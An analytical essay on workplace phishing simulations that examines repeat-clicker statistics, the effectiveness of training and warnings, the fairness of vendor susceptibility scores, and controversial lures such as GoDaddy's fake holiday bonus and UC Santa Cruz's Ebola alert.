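About as many people clicked at least twice as we would expect if everyone were equally susceptible. An employer that calls someone a repeat clicker after two clicks in eight tests is therefore labeling a group that chance alone could have produced. But roughly 690 employees clicked at least four times, while chance would have produced between about 150 and 240. One employee clicked on all eight emails. If everyone were equally susceptible, the probability that anyone among 19,789 people would do so would be below 1 in 700.

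Employees differ in how likely they are to click, even though the share with at least two clicks matches what we would expect if they were all alike. In that case, about two thirds would have clicked at least once, but only 56% did. Differences between people increase both the number who never click and the number who click often, and the share with at least two clicks happens to stay about the same.

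The calculation also assumes that everybody received eight emails and that the lessons had no effect. Staff joined and left, so the average person received about seven and a half. With fewer emails, chance would produce fewer repeat clickers, so the excess at three and four clicks is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

To estimate what past clicks imply about the next email, we can model employees' chances of clicking with a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities that differ between people, with an average of 12.1% and a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Under this model, 56% of employees would click at least once, 26% at least twice, 10% at least three times and 3.5% at least four times, which is very close to what happened. On the next email of average difficulty, an employee with no clicks would have a 7.5% chance of clicking, one with two clicks 17%, and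 one with four clicks 27%.

So even someone who fell for half of the tests would probably ignore the next one. The group with four or more clicks is small, and the model predicts that it will produce only about 8% of the clicks in the next round. I would treat these figures as approximate, because a model with two adjustable numbers can easily fit four observations. Allowing for variation in email difficulty would also make the differences between people somewhat larger.

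The company that Lain and colleagues studied also sent each participant eight emails, and 1,448 participants, or 9.8%, clicked on at least two. Chance alone would produce about 8.3%, according to a similar calculation that allows for the warnings some of them saw. Here too, there were more repeat clickers than expected, but not many more.

### Age, gender and type of work

An employer could also try to predict clicks from what it already knows about its staff. Lain and colleagues grouped participants by how they used computers at work. People who mostly used one specialized program, such as the sales software in a branch, clicked more than both office workers who used computers all day and field staff who rarely used them. These last two groups did not differ significantly, so practice with computers does not fully explain who clicks. The researchers suggest that branch workers may expect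 to deal with email as part of the job, while field staff are more suspicious of any message.

Age also mattered. Employees aged 18 and 19 clicked most, and those in their fifties were more at risk than those in their twenties or over 60. Gender by itself made no significant difference. Most branch workers were women, so a simple comparison of men and women would partly have compared jobs. Women were more susceptible than men among office workers but less susceptible among branch workers.

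This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about gender and age. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a literature review, cites early work in which women fell for phishing more often than men and later work that found no relationship with gender. According to *A review of organization-oriented phishing research*, older staff at multinational financial organizations were more vulnerable, but older users at privacy-technology companies were not. One study in that review found that younger people were more likely to open the emails and older people more likely to go on to the phishing site, so the effect of age may depend on which step researchers count.

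Some research has also looked at personality. In *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024) sent participants at a university four phishing emails and four harmless ones over four weeks. Repeat clickers checked their email more often but spent less time working online. They also enjoyed effortful thinking less (a lower "need for cognition") and believed more strongly that their own actions determine what happens to them. But Rozema and Davis list the sample as 117 students, and with four phishing emails each, there cannot have been many repeat clickers.

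Even the reliable differences are tiny. Age and type of computer use each account for less than 0.2% of the variation in how often employees clicked, based on the test statistics that Lain and colleagues report. With more than 14,000 participants, a study can detect an effect far too small to help predict what a given employee will do. A 2021 review by Tornblad and colleagues, which Hydari and colleagues summarize, collected 32 characteristics that studies had linked to susceptibility and found that no single one strongly predicted it across settings.

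### Predictions for groups and for individuals

Past clicks still help predict how groups will behave. At the university's rates, an employer can expect about 200 clicks from 1,000 people who clicked last time, and about 93 from 1,000 who did not. If people click independently, chance will usually move the first figure by at most about 25 and the second by at most about 18, so the groups will almost certainly differ. The real margins are wider, because the next email may be easier or harder to spot than average. Still, an employer could reasonably use such figures to decide which departments get stricter filtering first.

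The same rates are much less informative about individuals, which matters if a manager wants to use them in a performance review. If one employee clicked on the last email and another did not, and both receive the next one, there is about a 73% chance that neither will click, an 18% chance that only the earlier clicker will, a 7% chance that only the other will, and a 2% chance that both will.

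## Extra training and warnings for people judged to be at risk

Even a weak prediction may be worth acting on if the action helps the employee and has few downsides. Employers usually respond to a record of clicks with a compulsory course, but they can instead change the warnings an employee sees when she comes across a suspicious message or website.

### A mandatory course after five clicks

*Evaluation of a Mandatory Phishing Training Program for High-Risk Employees at a US Healthcare System* (Gordon, Wright and colleagues, 2019) followed 5,416 employees through 20 simulated phishing campaigns between July 2015 and May 2018. After the fifteenth campaign, the health system introduced mandatory training for "offenders", employees who had clicked on at least five of the emails. There were 772 of them, about one employee in seven. Of all the employees, only 17.9% never clicked, and 65.3% clicked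 at least twice.

The program had no substantial effect. Click rates fell over the 20 campaigns among both offenders and non-offenders, and offenders were still more likely to click than non-offenders after the training began. Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, puts offenders' click rates in the later campaigns at between 10% and 25%.

The general decline would have made almost any late addition look useful. Gordon also led *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, which covers more than 2.9 million simulated emails at six institutions. Employees there also became less likely to click as the campaigns went on.

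### Regression to the mean

Choosing people because of their bad results creates a further problem. Someone who clicks on four emails out of eight is probably more susceptible than average, but she has probably also been unlucky. Perhaps two of the lures matched things she was expecting that week. She may still be susceptible in the next round of tests, but there is no reason to expect the same bad luck. Her results will therefore tend to move back toward the average even if nobody does anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

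The model fitted earlier to the UC San Diego Health figures gives an idea of its size. In that model, the best forecast of an employee's next click rate is

average + *w* × (her past rate − average), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + 13).

Here *n* is the number of emails she has received, and the 13 comes from how much employees differ from one another. After eight emails, *w* is about 0.38. For an employee who clicked on half of them, the forecast is 12.1% + 0.38 × 37.9 points, or about 27%. An employer that sent such people on a course that had no effect would still see their click rate fall by nearly half. The fall is smaller with a longer record. After 15 emails, *w* is about 0.54, and the forecast for someone who clicked on five of them (33%) is about 23%. These forecasts are only a rough guide to Gordon's health system, which had different staff and different emails, but they suggest that later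 click rates of 10% to 25% could occur without any course.

Vendors' success stories often have this form. Censinet describes a US healthcare provider that trained 237 "high-risk" users on callback phishing, in which an email asks the recipient to phone a number. Their failure rate fell from 7.5% to 5.4%, which Censinet presents as a 28% reduction in risk. If each person took one test before the training and one after, about 18 people failed the first and 13 the second. Chance could easily produce a difference of five people. And if the provider picked these users because they had failed earlier tests, we should expect some improvement even without the training.

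Gordon and colleagues studied a health system that picked people for training because of their earlier clicks. Regression to the mean should have made those people's later results look better even if the training was useless, yet the study found no substantial effect. A large benefit is therefore unlikely.

The training may still have had a small benefit. The non-offenders are a poor control group, because they clicked less to begin with and may have had different jobs. Without training, the offenders might have improved more slowly than their colleagues. To find out, the health system could have postponed the course for a random half of the 772 offenders. If about a fifth of them clicked on each email, five further campaigns would have given a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points. Failing that, it could have compared people who had clicked exactly five times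 with people who had clicked four times and so just missed the threshold for the course.

Even a course that stopped every repeat clicker from clicking again would leave most clicks in place. In the UC San Diego model, people with four or more clicks in eight tests account for only about 8% of the next round's clicks.

### Matching the training to the person

Repeat clickers may need different training more than they need extra training. *It’s a Match* (Schöni, Roch and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of this idea so far, with 342 people recruited online. The researchers scored each person’s proficiency on knowledge of phishing, attitudes to security and success at sorting real emails from fake ones. The training consisted of videos, an interactive quiz and banners with reminders. Some participants got the version designed for their level of proficiency, and others got a version picked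 at random.

Participants became better at detecting phishing, and the gains were clearest among those with matched training. Matched training also brought people who had started at different levels to about the same level. This convergence would be weak evidence by itself, because regression to the mean also pulls groups together. People who do badly on a first test tend to do better on the next, and people who do very well tend to do worse. The comparison with randomly chosen training is more informative, because regression affects those participants too.

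Still, an employer that gives everyone the same course would not pick that course at random. It is easy to do better than random assignment, which can give a beginner the version meant for an expert. Matching may be most useful for saving time, since people who already know the material can skip most of it.

The setting also favored training. Participants spent an average of 41 minutes on the study, whereas more than half of the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds. Over half of the participants had never taken a security course. Like the volunteers in the early laboratory studies, they knew they were looking for phishing.

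Other recent studies provide less evidence about personalization itself. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports a pilot in an academic setting of CyberGLA, a system that customizes lessons. The average quiz score was 93.3 with CyberGLA, 85.3 with a commercial course from Mimecast and 82 with no training. But participants described the CyberGLA modules as interactive and the alternative as static video, so the customization may not have caused the difference. Quiz scores also don't show how someone will respond to a real email.

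Personality might be another basis for choosing the training. *Toward Adaptive Privacy-Enhancing Training* (Cohen, Shabtai and Puzis, 2026) followed 105 people for five weeks and used sensors to record their actual security behavior. People who scored high on agreeableness, roughly a tendency to trust and cooperate, gained more from simulated attacks, while those who scored lower gained more from training about risks of omission, such as leaving a phone without a screen lock. But 105 people is a small sample for determining which training suits which personality. The next step is to assign new participants to training by their agreeableness score and see whether they do better than people assigned at random.

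Employers could also tailor training to the job, which requires no score. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of spear phishing emails written by language models, participants often became suspicious because a request came by email when they expected a genuine one to arrive by phone, on Teams or through an internal portal. A hospital could teach a billing clerk which requests it never makes by email, and it wouldn't need her click history to do so. The paper recommends comparing role-tailored training with generic training.

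### The Phishing Funnel Model

The Phishing Funnel Model (Abbasi, Dobolyi and colleagues, 2021) predicts what a particular employee will do with a particular phishing website, whereas a course has to work for every phishing message an employee may meet in the following months. The model divides the encounter into four stages: visiting the site, browsing it, considering it legitimate, and intending to transact. It is called a funnel because fewer people reach each successive stage. Suppose a clerk gets a link to a fake supplier portal. She may open it and leave at once, look around and become suspicious, or believe it is real and prepare to pay an invoice.

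The predictions use information about the user, such as her age and her past experience with similar sites, and about the threat, including how severe it is. They also use information about the anti-phishing tool on her computer, because someone who has seen the tool make mistakes may disregard its next warning. The same employee can therefore count as high risk on one site and low risk on another. This fits the finding from the university's 17 campaigns that clicking on one lure predicts clicking on another much better when the two are similar.

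Abbasi and colleagues tested the funnel model for 12 months at two organizations, on 1,278 employees and 49,373 interactions with phishing threats, or about 39 per employee, far more than a typical simulation program records. They judged the predictions by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The funnel model beat the competing methods by 8% to 52% on this measure. It also correctly predicted visits to high-severity threats 96% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of false positives, because a model that predicted a visit in every case would never miss one.

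In a three-month follow-up with 1,218 employees, some received warnings guided by the model's predictions. They were significantly less likely to interact with phishing threats than employees who got standard warnings or warnings guided by rival models. Abbasi and colleagues estimate that using the model saved nearly $1,900 more per employee than the alternatives did.

This is better evidence for acting on individual risk than anything from the mandatory courses, because the comparison was with other warnings rather than with no protection. The dollar figure needs more caution because it depends on both the cost of a phishing incident and the number of incidents the warnings prevent. An organization with cheaper incidents would save less from the same change in behavior. The figure also cannot be compared with the 1.7-point gain from training at UC San Diego Health. The team that built the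 model also ran the tests, and a different employer would need to check that the predictions hold for its own staff and software.

### Warnings worded for different decision styles

The funnel model adapts warnings to predicted behavior. Other researchers have tried adapting the wording to how people make decisions. The idea is that someone who likes to weigh evidence may respond to an explanation, while someone who relies on advice may respond better to an expert's recommendation. Researchers call a message a nudge when it steers people toward a choice without forcing it.

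The most encouraging result comes from *Nudge me right*, in which Peer, Egelman and colleagues (2020) measured people's decision-making styles and used them to choose a password nudge for each person. They report that personalization made the nudges up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one. A poster by Pe’er and colleagues describes the result as passwords "four times stronger", which is a different claim and less impressive than it sounds. If strength means the number of guesses an attacker needs, adding one random lowercase letter makes a password 26 times stronger.

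The results for browser warnings were much less encouraging. *Personalized Security Messaging* (Malkin, Mathur and colleagues, 2017), a study by several of the same researchers, tested warnings written for each of five decision styles on 1,276 people who had reached a page with an invalid security certificate. A few effects varied with decision style, but for most of the messages the researchers could not show any effect on behavior. Many participants had paid little attention to the text, which limits how much better wording can help.

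Research on privacy choices supports the same conclusion. The Living Library's *Can privacy nudges be tailored to individuals’ decision making and personality traits* describes three studies, one a replication, that tested whether these traits predict how much people disclose after a nudge. None found a robust link. Tailoring may have worked better for passwords because choosing one takes a minute of deliberate effort, while people often dismiss a warning to get on with something else. But the studies differ in many other ways. On present evidence, an employer has little reason to give its staff personality tests in order to reword its security warnings.

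### After the mistake or before it

A mandatory course prevents a breach only if the employer selects the right people, they take the lesson in, and they remember it months later while thinking about something else. A warning skips most of these steps because it appears during the encounter. This is probably the main reason the funnel model did better than the course for offenders, although nobody has compared the two directly. The studies measured different things, and the model also had information about the threat that no course could have given in advance.

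The two approaches also differ in how much a mistake affects the employee. If the employer wrongly flags a careful employee, a stronger warning may delay her by a few seconds. A course takes longer, and she learns from being assigned it that her employer considers her a risk. CREST, a British research center on security threats, summarizes an experiment that compared a forced course, a brief training message and the loss of a performance payment. All three reduced susceptibility to phishing, but the forced course also made people worse at their main task, increased their anxiety and mental workload, and seemed less fair to them. An employer that wants to train people after a mistake should therefore try the brief message first.

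Software can warn people about a website only if it has flagged the site as suspicious. If it misses an attack, the clerk gets no warning, however accurately the model predicted that she would fall for it. If a site is clearly malicious, the software can block it for everyone without predicting who would be fooled. Personal predictions are most useful between these cases, when a site looks suspicious but may be genuine, because blocking it would stop some legitimate work and warning everyone would teach people to ignore warnings.

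## An executive assistant scored as high risk: are susceptibility scores fair?

An executive assistant has worked at NorthBridge for twenty years. The company is trying out PhiShield, software that scores each employee's susceptibility to phishing from 0 to 100, and she scores 90, or "very high risk". Her main indicator is "authority responsive", meaning that she does what the company's leaders ask. A new department manager leaves her off the Executive Committee, reasoning that someone so obedient would probably also obey a fake email from an executive. Nobody had told her that the score could affect her place on the committee. She gets a brief explanation and no way to appeal.

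Both companies are invented. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) present the case in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* as an exercise for ethics reviewers and call such scenarios "fictional but realistic-looking". The case therefore doesn't show how often this happens, though commercial products already have many of PhiShield's features.

The manager's worry has some basis, since a fraudster who poses as an executive relies on quick obedience. But leaving the assistant off a committee does not stop a fraudster's email from reaching her. NorthBridge's security department defends the software by pointing to a 19% fall in clicks on phishing tests during the pilot. A before-and-after figure can't establish that the software caused that fall, and even if it could, the fall would not justify the manager's decision.

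### How vendors compute a score

The vendor PhishingBox publishes its formula. In slightly simplified form, PhishingBox's *What Is Risk Score and How Does it Work?* gives it as:

risk score = (0.40 × phishing + 0.40 × training + 0.20 × exposure) × role multiplier

Each of the three parts runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean more risk. The phishing part reflects what the employee did in phishing simulations, including clicking, giving up a password and reporting the email. The training part reflects whether she finished her courses on time. The exposure part covers outside signals, such as her password turning up in a data leak. The role multiplier ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 and depends on her department, job title and how many people report to her. An optional "booster" can move it up or down within those limits.

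PhishingBox gives the example of a system administrator who clicked in two simulations and gave up his password once. He scores 75 for phishing, 60 for training and 60 for exposure, so his weighted sum is 30 + 24 + 12 = 66. His powerful job and a small booster bring the multiplier to 1.4, which makes his final score 92.4, or "critical". A colleague with the same record and the lowest multiplier would score 52.8, or "moderate".

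The score therefore combines how likely someone is to be fooled with how much damage an attacker could do from that person's account. A security office needs to know both when it decides which accounts to protect first. But a manager who sees 92 beside one name and 53 beside another will probably think the first person is more careless, even though the two behaved identically.

The weight on training is harder to defend. If the administrator had the best possible training score, 0, his total would fall from 92.4 to 58.8 and his label from "critical" to "moderate". But at UC San Diego Health, employees who were overdue for the annual course clicked about as often as those who had just taken it, so he could lower his score a great deal without becoming any harder to fool.

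The training vendor KnowBe4 no longer counts job title in its risk score, calling it a "static, non-remediable attribute". The score goes up when an employee clicks on a phishing link or visits a malicious website, and goes down when she reports a phishing email or completes training. Employers cannot change how much each factor counts. Scores run from 10 to 90, and KnowBe4 labels scores of 54 or higher "critical".

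Part of the KnowBe4 score depends on which products the employer has bought rather than on the employee. If the employer lacks the product that monitors a type of behavior, KnowBe4 assumes that the behavior is somewhat risky. The employer's purchases also limit which scores are possible. With only the training and phishing modules, scores range from 26.0 to 52.4, so even the worst record cannot be "critical". Adding the button for reporting suspicious emails raises the maximum to 55.0.

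Some products act on an employee's record automatically. Mimecast's *Enhance Human Risk Management Through Targeted Simulation* describes a system that finds people who repeatedly fail simulations and applies stricter scanning to their email. Other products label employees. Microsoft's *Insights and reports for Attack simulation training* defines a "repeat offender" as someone who was compromised in consecutive simulations, two by default. Suppose an employer counts every click as a compromise, and every employee has the same 12.7% chance of clicking in each simulation, the average rate at UC San Diego Health. About 10% of staff would then become "repeat offenders" within eight simulations by chance alone.

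### Equally careful people, unequal scores

Suppose two equally careful employees each get one of the UC San Diego Health emails. One gets the vacation notice (click rate 30.80%) and the other gets the Outlook message (1.82%). If exactly one of them clicks, the odds are about 24 to 1 that it is the person who got the vacation notice.

An employer can largely solve this by sending everyone the same emails over the year, or by comparing each person's clicks with the number an average colleague would have made on the same emails. PhishingBox's formula has no separate term for difficulty. Personalized tests may make the problem worse. Techzine reports that KnowBe4 uses AI agents to write simulations tailored to an employee's industry, job and region. Such tests are more realistic, but people who have taken different tests are harder to compare.

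Some jobs also attract more dangerous messages than others. A recruiter has to open résumés from strangers, while a programmer may rarely hear from anyone outside the company. If each opens one in fifty of the malicious attachments they receive, and the recruiter receives ten times as many, she will have ten times as many incidents even though her judgment is just as good. CREST's *Phishing your staff* advises employers to ask why people clicked instead of who clicked. A finance team that keeps falling for fake invoices may benefit more from a safer way to receive invoices than from individual scores.

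The assistant at NorthBridge has a different complaint, that the software counts her good habits against her. She answers executives' emails in under three minutes on average, uses phrases such as "Right away" and rarely departs from the formal workflow. These observations come from her ordinary work, not from a test of whether she can tell a real request from a fake one. Her respect for procedure should arguably lower her score, because a fraudster posing as an executive often asks for an exception, such as an urgent payment without the usual approval, and someone who follows procedure would refuse.

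One item on the dashboard does suggest a weakness: she rarely refers unusual requests to IT or to colleagues. NorthBridge could have asked her to start doing so, and given the rest of the dashboard, she would probably have complied.

### Age, language and disability

PhiShield's fictional makers say the software does not use protected attributes directly, but job role, seniority, language and reporting structure may influence its scores. A score that uses seniority can still vary with age, even if age itself is left out. An employee writing in a second language may rely on polite set phrases, which the software could count as deference. Disability could also affect scores. Someone with dyslexia may find it harder to notice a misspelled web address, and someone who uses a screen reader can't see that a logo looks wrong.

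These are plausible ways for a score to disadvantage people, not measured effects. In the 15-month company study by Lain and colleagues, age accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in how often people clicked. But a score that also uses writing style and seniority could correlate with age much more strongly than clicks do.

The security company Sophos lowers a person's identity-risk score if their department, job title, city or employee type belongs to a lower-risk group. Employees can do little to change any of these. City can also be a proxy for ethnicity, and employee type can be a proxy for sex or age if part-time or temporary staff are a separate category.

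KnowBe4 also judges people by a group they belong to when it raises new users' scores for up to 90 days. This is easier to defend because new employees at the European holding company described earlier fell for simulated emails disproportionately often. Newcomers can also remove the penalty early, one area of security at a time, for instance by completing a training module.

To find out whether susceptibility scores correlate with age or disability, an employer has to compare scores across groups, which requires knowing employees' ages and disabilities. Testing for bias may therefore require collecting more sensitive data than the scoring does. The employer could reduce the intrusion by having an outside auditor hold the data and report only group results.

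### Equal accuracy or equal false positive rates

Even an employer with all the data it needs has to decide what equal treatment means. It could require that a "high risk" flag be right equally often in every group, or that careful people have the same chance of being wrongly flagged in every group. Both requirements are reasonable, but they can conflict when one group is more susceptible than another.

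In this invented example, the flag is far more accurate than a log of past clicks would allow.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would fall for the next attack | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged, and would fall for it | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged, but would not | 200 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% (200 of 600) | 12.5% (100 of 800) |

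The flag is right 60% of the time in both groups, and it catches 75% of the susceptible people in both. But a careful person in group A is almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a careful person in group B. The reason is arithmetical:

false positive rate = *c* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

Here *p* is the share of the group that is susceptible, *c* is the share of susceptible people the flag catches, and *v* is the share of flags that are right. If the two groups have the same *c* and *v* but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, unless the flag is never wrong.

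The employer could lower group A's false positive rate to 12.5%, but then the groups would differ in how reliable their flags are or in what share of susceptible people the employer catches. If it still caught 300 susceptible people in group A, 80% of the flags there would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. If it kept the flags equally reliable in both groups, it could catch only about 28% of the susceptible people in group A, compared with 75% in group B.

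Which inequality is worse depends on what happens to people after the employer flags them, so no formula can determine it. If flagged people lose committee seats, false positive rates matter most, because a careful person in group A has done nothing to deserve a higher chance of losing hers. If they only get better email filtering, a false positive does little harm, and the employer should worry more about the susceptible people it misses.

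### The employer's case

Attackers already choose their targets. The security company Arctic Wolf's survey report, *Human Risk Behavior Snapshot* (2025), cites an analysis of 50 billion emails in which spear phishing made up less than 0.1% of messages but led to 66% of successful breaches. Criminals can find an executive's assistant on LinkedIn even if the employer declines to work out who is exposed.

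People other than employees also have something at stake. SC Media's *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test* (2026) points out that attacks on health care can lead to canceled procedures. Patients have no say in how carefully hospital staff read their email. The danger is also current. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 44% of the security professionals in one survey said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year.

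A score can direct help to the people who need it. Techzine describes an employer that disabled all links in one employee's email rather than relying on more training. This was possible because the job did not require clicking on links. Doing the same for everyone would have stopped a lot of work.

These arguments support help that is easy to give and harmless much better than they support penalties, because predictions about individuals are weak. In the earlier example, an employer flagged 125 people for one click, and only 25 of them clicked on the next email. If the employer scans links more strictly for all 125, about 100 people wait a few extra seconds unnecessarily. If it keeps all 125 off committees, about 100 lose a seat over a click they would not have repeated on the next email, and the other 25 still get the same emails.

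### How often employers punish people who click

Employers often respond to security mistakes with penalties. *Human cyber risk management by awareness professionals* (Blythe, Gray and Collins, 2020) found that 90% of the organizations surveyed used sanctions. According to CREST's breakdown, 63% had informed the employee's line manager, 42% had taken disciplinary action, 32% had reduced the employee's access and 15% had named and shamed people. The survey covered security lapses in general, not just clicks in simulations, and counted some fairly mild measures as sanctions, such as requiring employees to retake an online course.

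People can lose their jobs for falling for a real scam. Arctic Wolf surveyed 855 IT and security leaders in July 2025, and 77% said they had fired or would fire someone for falling for a scam such as phishing. That figure includes leaders who have never fired anyone, so it is not a dismissal rate. In the same survey, 65% admitted clicking a link that they thought could be phishing.

Failing a simulation seems to have milder consequences. In Gartner's *What action do you take when a user fails a simulated phishing test?*, an online poll with 83 participants, 94% said they required extra training, 5% revoked permissions and 2% took disciplinary action. But in IT Brew's *How to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* (2024), a security specialist said that a number of Fortune 50 companies, which are among the largest in the United States, fire anyone who fails three tests. At UC San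 Diego Health, 9.8% of employees clicked at least three times in eight months, so that rule would have meant firing about 1,900 of its 19,789 staff.

Recent figures from South Africa fall between these extremes. *Half of SA workers are punished for cybersecurity mistakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports KnowBe4 data in which half of organizations respond to an honest mistake with only coaching or learning support. The other half issue formal warnings or impose penalties such as suspension or demotion, though none said they would dismiss anyone.

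The main practical objection to punishment is that frightened employees hide their mistakes. Anna Collard, a security adviser at KnowBe4, argues in Gibson's article that a click reported within minutes is a minor incident, while one an employee hides may go undetected for weeks. This is plausible, but the survey evidence is mixed. In Arctic Wolf's survey, 97% of end users said they felt comfortable reporting security problems. But those respondents included middle and senior managers, who may have less to fear than a billing clerk. People may also feel comfortable reporting a suspicious email but not admitting that they clicked on it.

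Arctic Wolf recommends educating people instead of firing them, but its press release overstates the evidence for this. In the release, Arctic Wolf (2025) claims that companies emphasizing corrective training report "an 88% reduction in risk". In the full report, 88% is the share of leaders who called their corrective measures effective.

### Conditions for a fair score

The employer's case for scoring depends on using the scores to help people, so the employer should rule out any effect on pay, promotion, discipline or committee seats before it collects the data. Limiting someone's access is a borderline case. Removing administrator rights that an employee never uses protects her without affecting her work, but removing a system she needs is in practice a demotion.

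A promise like this is easier to keep if few people can see the scores. NorthBridge's manager could not have acted on a label he had never seen. Commercial products tend to encourage wider sharing. KnowBe4 offers reports organized by manager and a chart of the ten "Riskiest Users", which names ten people however careful the workforce is. When KnowBe4 launched its first risk score, it reported that its founder, Stu Sjouwerman, said IT, security teams and HR "absolutely have to know" how risky their users are. Security staff may need individual scores to adjust someone's protection, but HR does not, and a manager can plan training with figures for the whole team.

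Old mistakes should also stop counting. At PhishingBox, each finding loses 12.5% of its original weight every 90 days, so a click counts for half as much after about a year and disappears after two. The University of Toronto tells its users that incidents affect their risk scores for 365 days. Dropping old clicks makes scores somewhat less accurate, because people who had clicked at the university with 17 campaigns were still more likely to click again six months later. But this does little harm if the scores are used only to decide who gets help.

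An employee should be able to learn what her score is based on. A useful explanation would list the emails she clicked on, how many of her colleagues clicked on the same ones, and how uncertain the prediction is. PhiShield records its confidence in each score but does not show it to the people it scores. A score such as 90 out of 100 should be explained carefully, because readers may mistake it for a 90% chance of being fooled. The earlier estimate was only 27% even for someone who had clicked on half of the UC San Diego Health tests.

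Finally, she needs a way to challenge the score. Prégent and Grinbaum's list of possible safeguards includes a way to contest outcomes that seem unfair, and checks against "unfair or stigmatising profiling". KnowBe4 allows no manual adjustment of its scores. This stops a manager from raising the score of someone he dislikes, but an appeal can succeed only by correcting the underlying record, for example by deleting a click that an automatic scanner made. Every observation about the assistant at NorthBridge may have been accurate, in which case correcting the record would not have helped her. She needed someone with the authority to overrule the manager's conclusion that her reliability made her unfit for the committee.

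## The GoDaddy bonus email: deception and consent in phishing simulations

Even an employer that never scores or punishes anyone has to deceive its staff to run a phishing simulation. Usually the deception is trivial, such as a fake password notice. GoDaddy, an American domain registration and web hosting company, caused a public outcry by using an email about a bonus as its lure.

### A $650 holiday bonus

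On December 14, 2020, hundreds of GoDaddy employees received an email with a snowflake and the words "GoDaddy Holiday Party". The company seemed to be offering each of them a one-time bonus of $650 in place of the annual party, which could not go ahead that year. To get the money in time for the holidays, they had to choose their location and fill in their details by that Friday.

According to The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020), about 500 people clicked. Two days later the company's chief security officer wrote to them, "you failed our recent phishing test," and said they had to retake a course on social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Without the exact number of recipients, nobody outside the company can tell whether 500 clicks was a lot.

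GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees during the pandemic, so many recipients had reason to worry about money. The email was also unusually hard to spot because the sender's address ended in Godaddy.com. Employees who checked the address, as security courses advise, would have seen their own employer's domain.

GoDaddy apologized on Christmas Eve. In a statement to the news agency AFP, quoted in CBS News' *GoDaddy apologizes for "insensitive" phishing email offering bonuses to employees*, it defended the test by saying it "mimicked real attempts in play today" but accepted that it had to be more sensitive to its staff. It could have learned this from the newspaper company Tribune Publishing, which three months earlier had sent its employees a fake offer of bonuses between $5,000 and $10,000 and apologized after several of them complained on Twitter.

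### An Ebola case at Santa Cruz

On Sunday, August 18, 2024, employees of the University of California, Santa Cruz received an email with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". A staff member had supposedly caught the virus in South Africa. The university's information security team had made the story up for a phishing simulation.

UC Santa Cruz's health center posted a correction, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), the same day. On Monday the university's security chief, Brian Hall, apologized for causing "unnecessary panic" and perhaps weakening trust in public health messages. He also regretted spreading harmful information about South Africa.

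One recipient, the sociologist Alicia Riley, studies deaths from infectious disease. She told Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site, that she believed the email at first. She then checked with colleagues, contacted a friend who had worked in Liberia during its Ebola outbreak, and reported the message to the IT department. A few hours later she got a reply congratulating her on identifying a simulated phishing email. Riley would count as a success in a simulation log, yet she was angry enough to write to the security team about the harm the simulation had done.

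Her case points to a flaw in relying on the training page to undo the deception. Someone who reads about an Ebola case, believes it and calls her family without clicking the link never sees that page.

A false outbreak alert can also do more lasting damage than a false bonus. An employee who ignores a genuine emergency alert because the last one was a trick may endanger herself and others, whereas one who ignores a genuine bonus email can still collect the money the next week.

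### Realistic lures and cruel ones

Both employers could reasonably argue that criminals send such messages too. In *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (Hughey, 2024), a Santa Cruz vice provost told his staff that the Ebola test was "based on a real incident". Testing staff with only easy, polite emails can give an employer false confidence. If UC San Diego Health had sent only its Outlook password email, it would have thought its staff were nearly immune.

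The same dispute arose again in June 2026, when Newfoundland and Labrador Health Services in Canada sent thousands of nurses, doctors and other workers a phishing test that offered a paid day off. The authority had good reason to test its staff, because in 2021 a hacker with a stolen password had broken into the province's health systems, stolen health information and disabled some systems for months. But the email presented the day off as a reward for work on a new computer system, and the head of the nurses' union said that members had worked mandatory overtime and been refused leave before the launch. One employee quoted in *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (Barry, 2026) teared up on reading the email because she thought someone had finally recognized her work. She "was left feeling foolish" when she learned it was a test.

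An employer can make a phishing test difficult without being cruel or promising anyone money. At UC San Diego Health, one of the two most effective lures was an email about the dress code, not a reward or an emergency.

The employer would still not learn how staff respond to fake bonuses in particular, and people who resist one kind of lure may fall for another. But it could measure this without deceiving everyone, because a random sample of 400 people would give the click rate to within about 5 percentage points. It should also consider what it would do with the result. For example, announcing that it never asks people to claim bonuses through an emailed link would help whether the click rate was 10% or 40%.

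GoDaddy's email also differed morally from a criminal's, because GoDaddy was lying about what it would do itself, to people who depended on it for their pay, and it had the power to keep the promise. The Newfoundland health authority could also keep its promise, and the nurses' union asked it to grant the day off.

A lure like the fake bonus email is justified only if its possible benefit is large. But training employees after they clicked made little difference at UC San Diego Health, and that trial gave no evidence that crueler lures teach people more.

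### Stress, trust and reporting

Ordinary simulations seem to upset people much less than these cases suggest. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) describes an unannounced simulation that a manufacturer with more than 16,000 employees ran in January 2023, with a questionnaire added for the study. The company sent each employee one of three emails, two that appeared to come from the company and one from Microsoft's support team. Of the 7,554 people who clicked on the email or reported it, 408 filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed 21 employees at length. Most participants saw the simulation as positive and effective, including those who had clicked.

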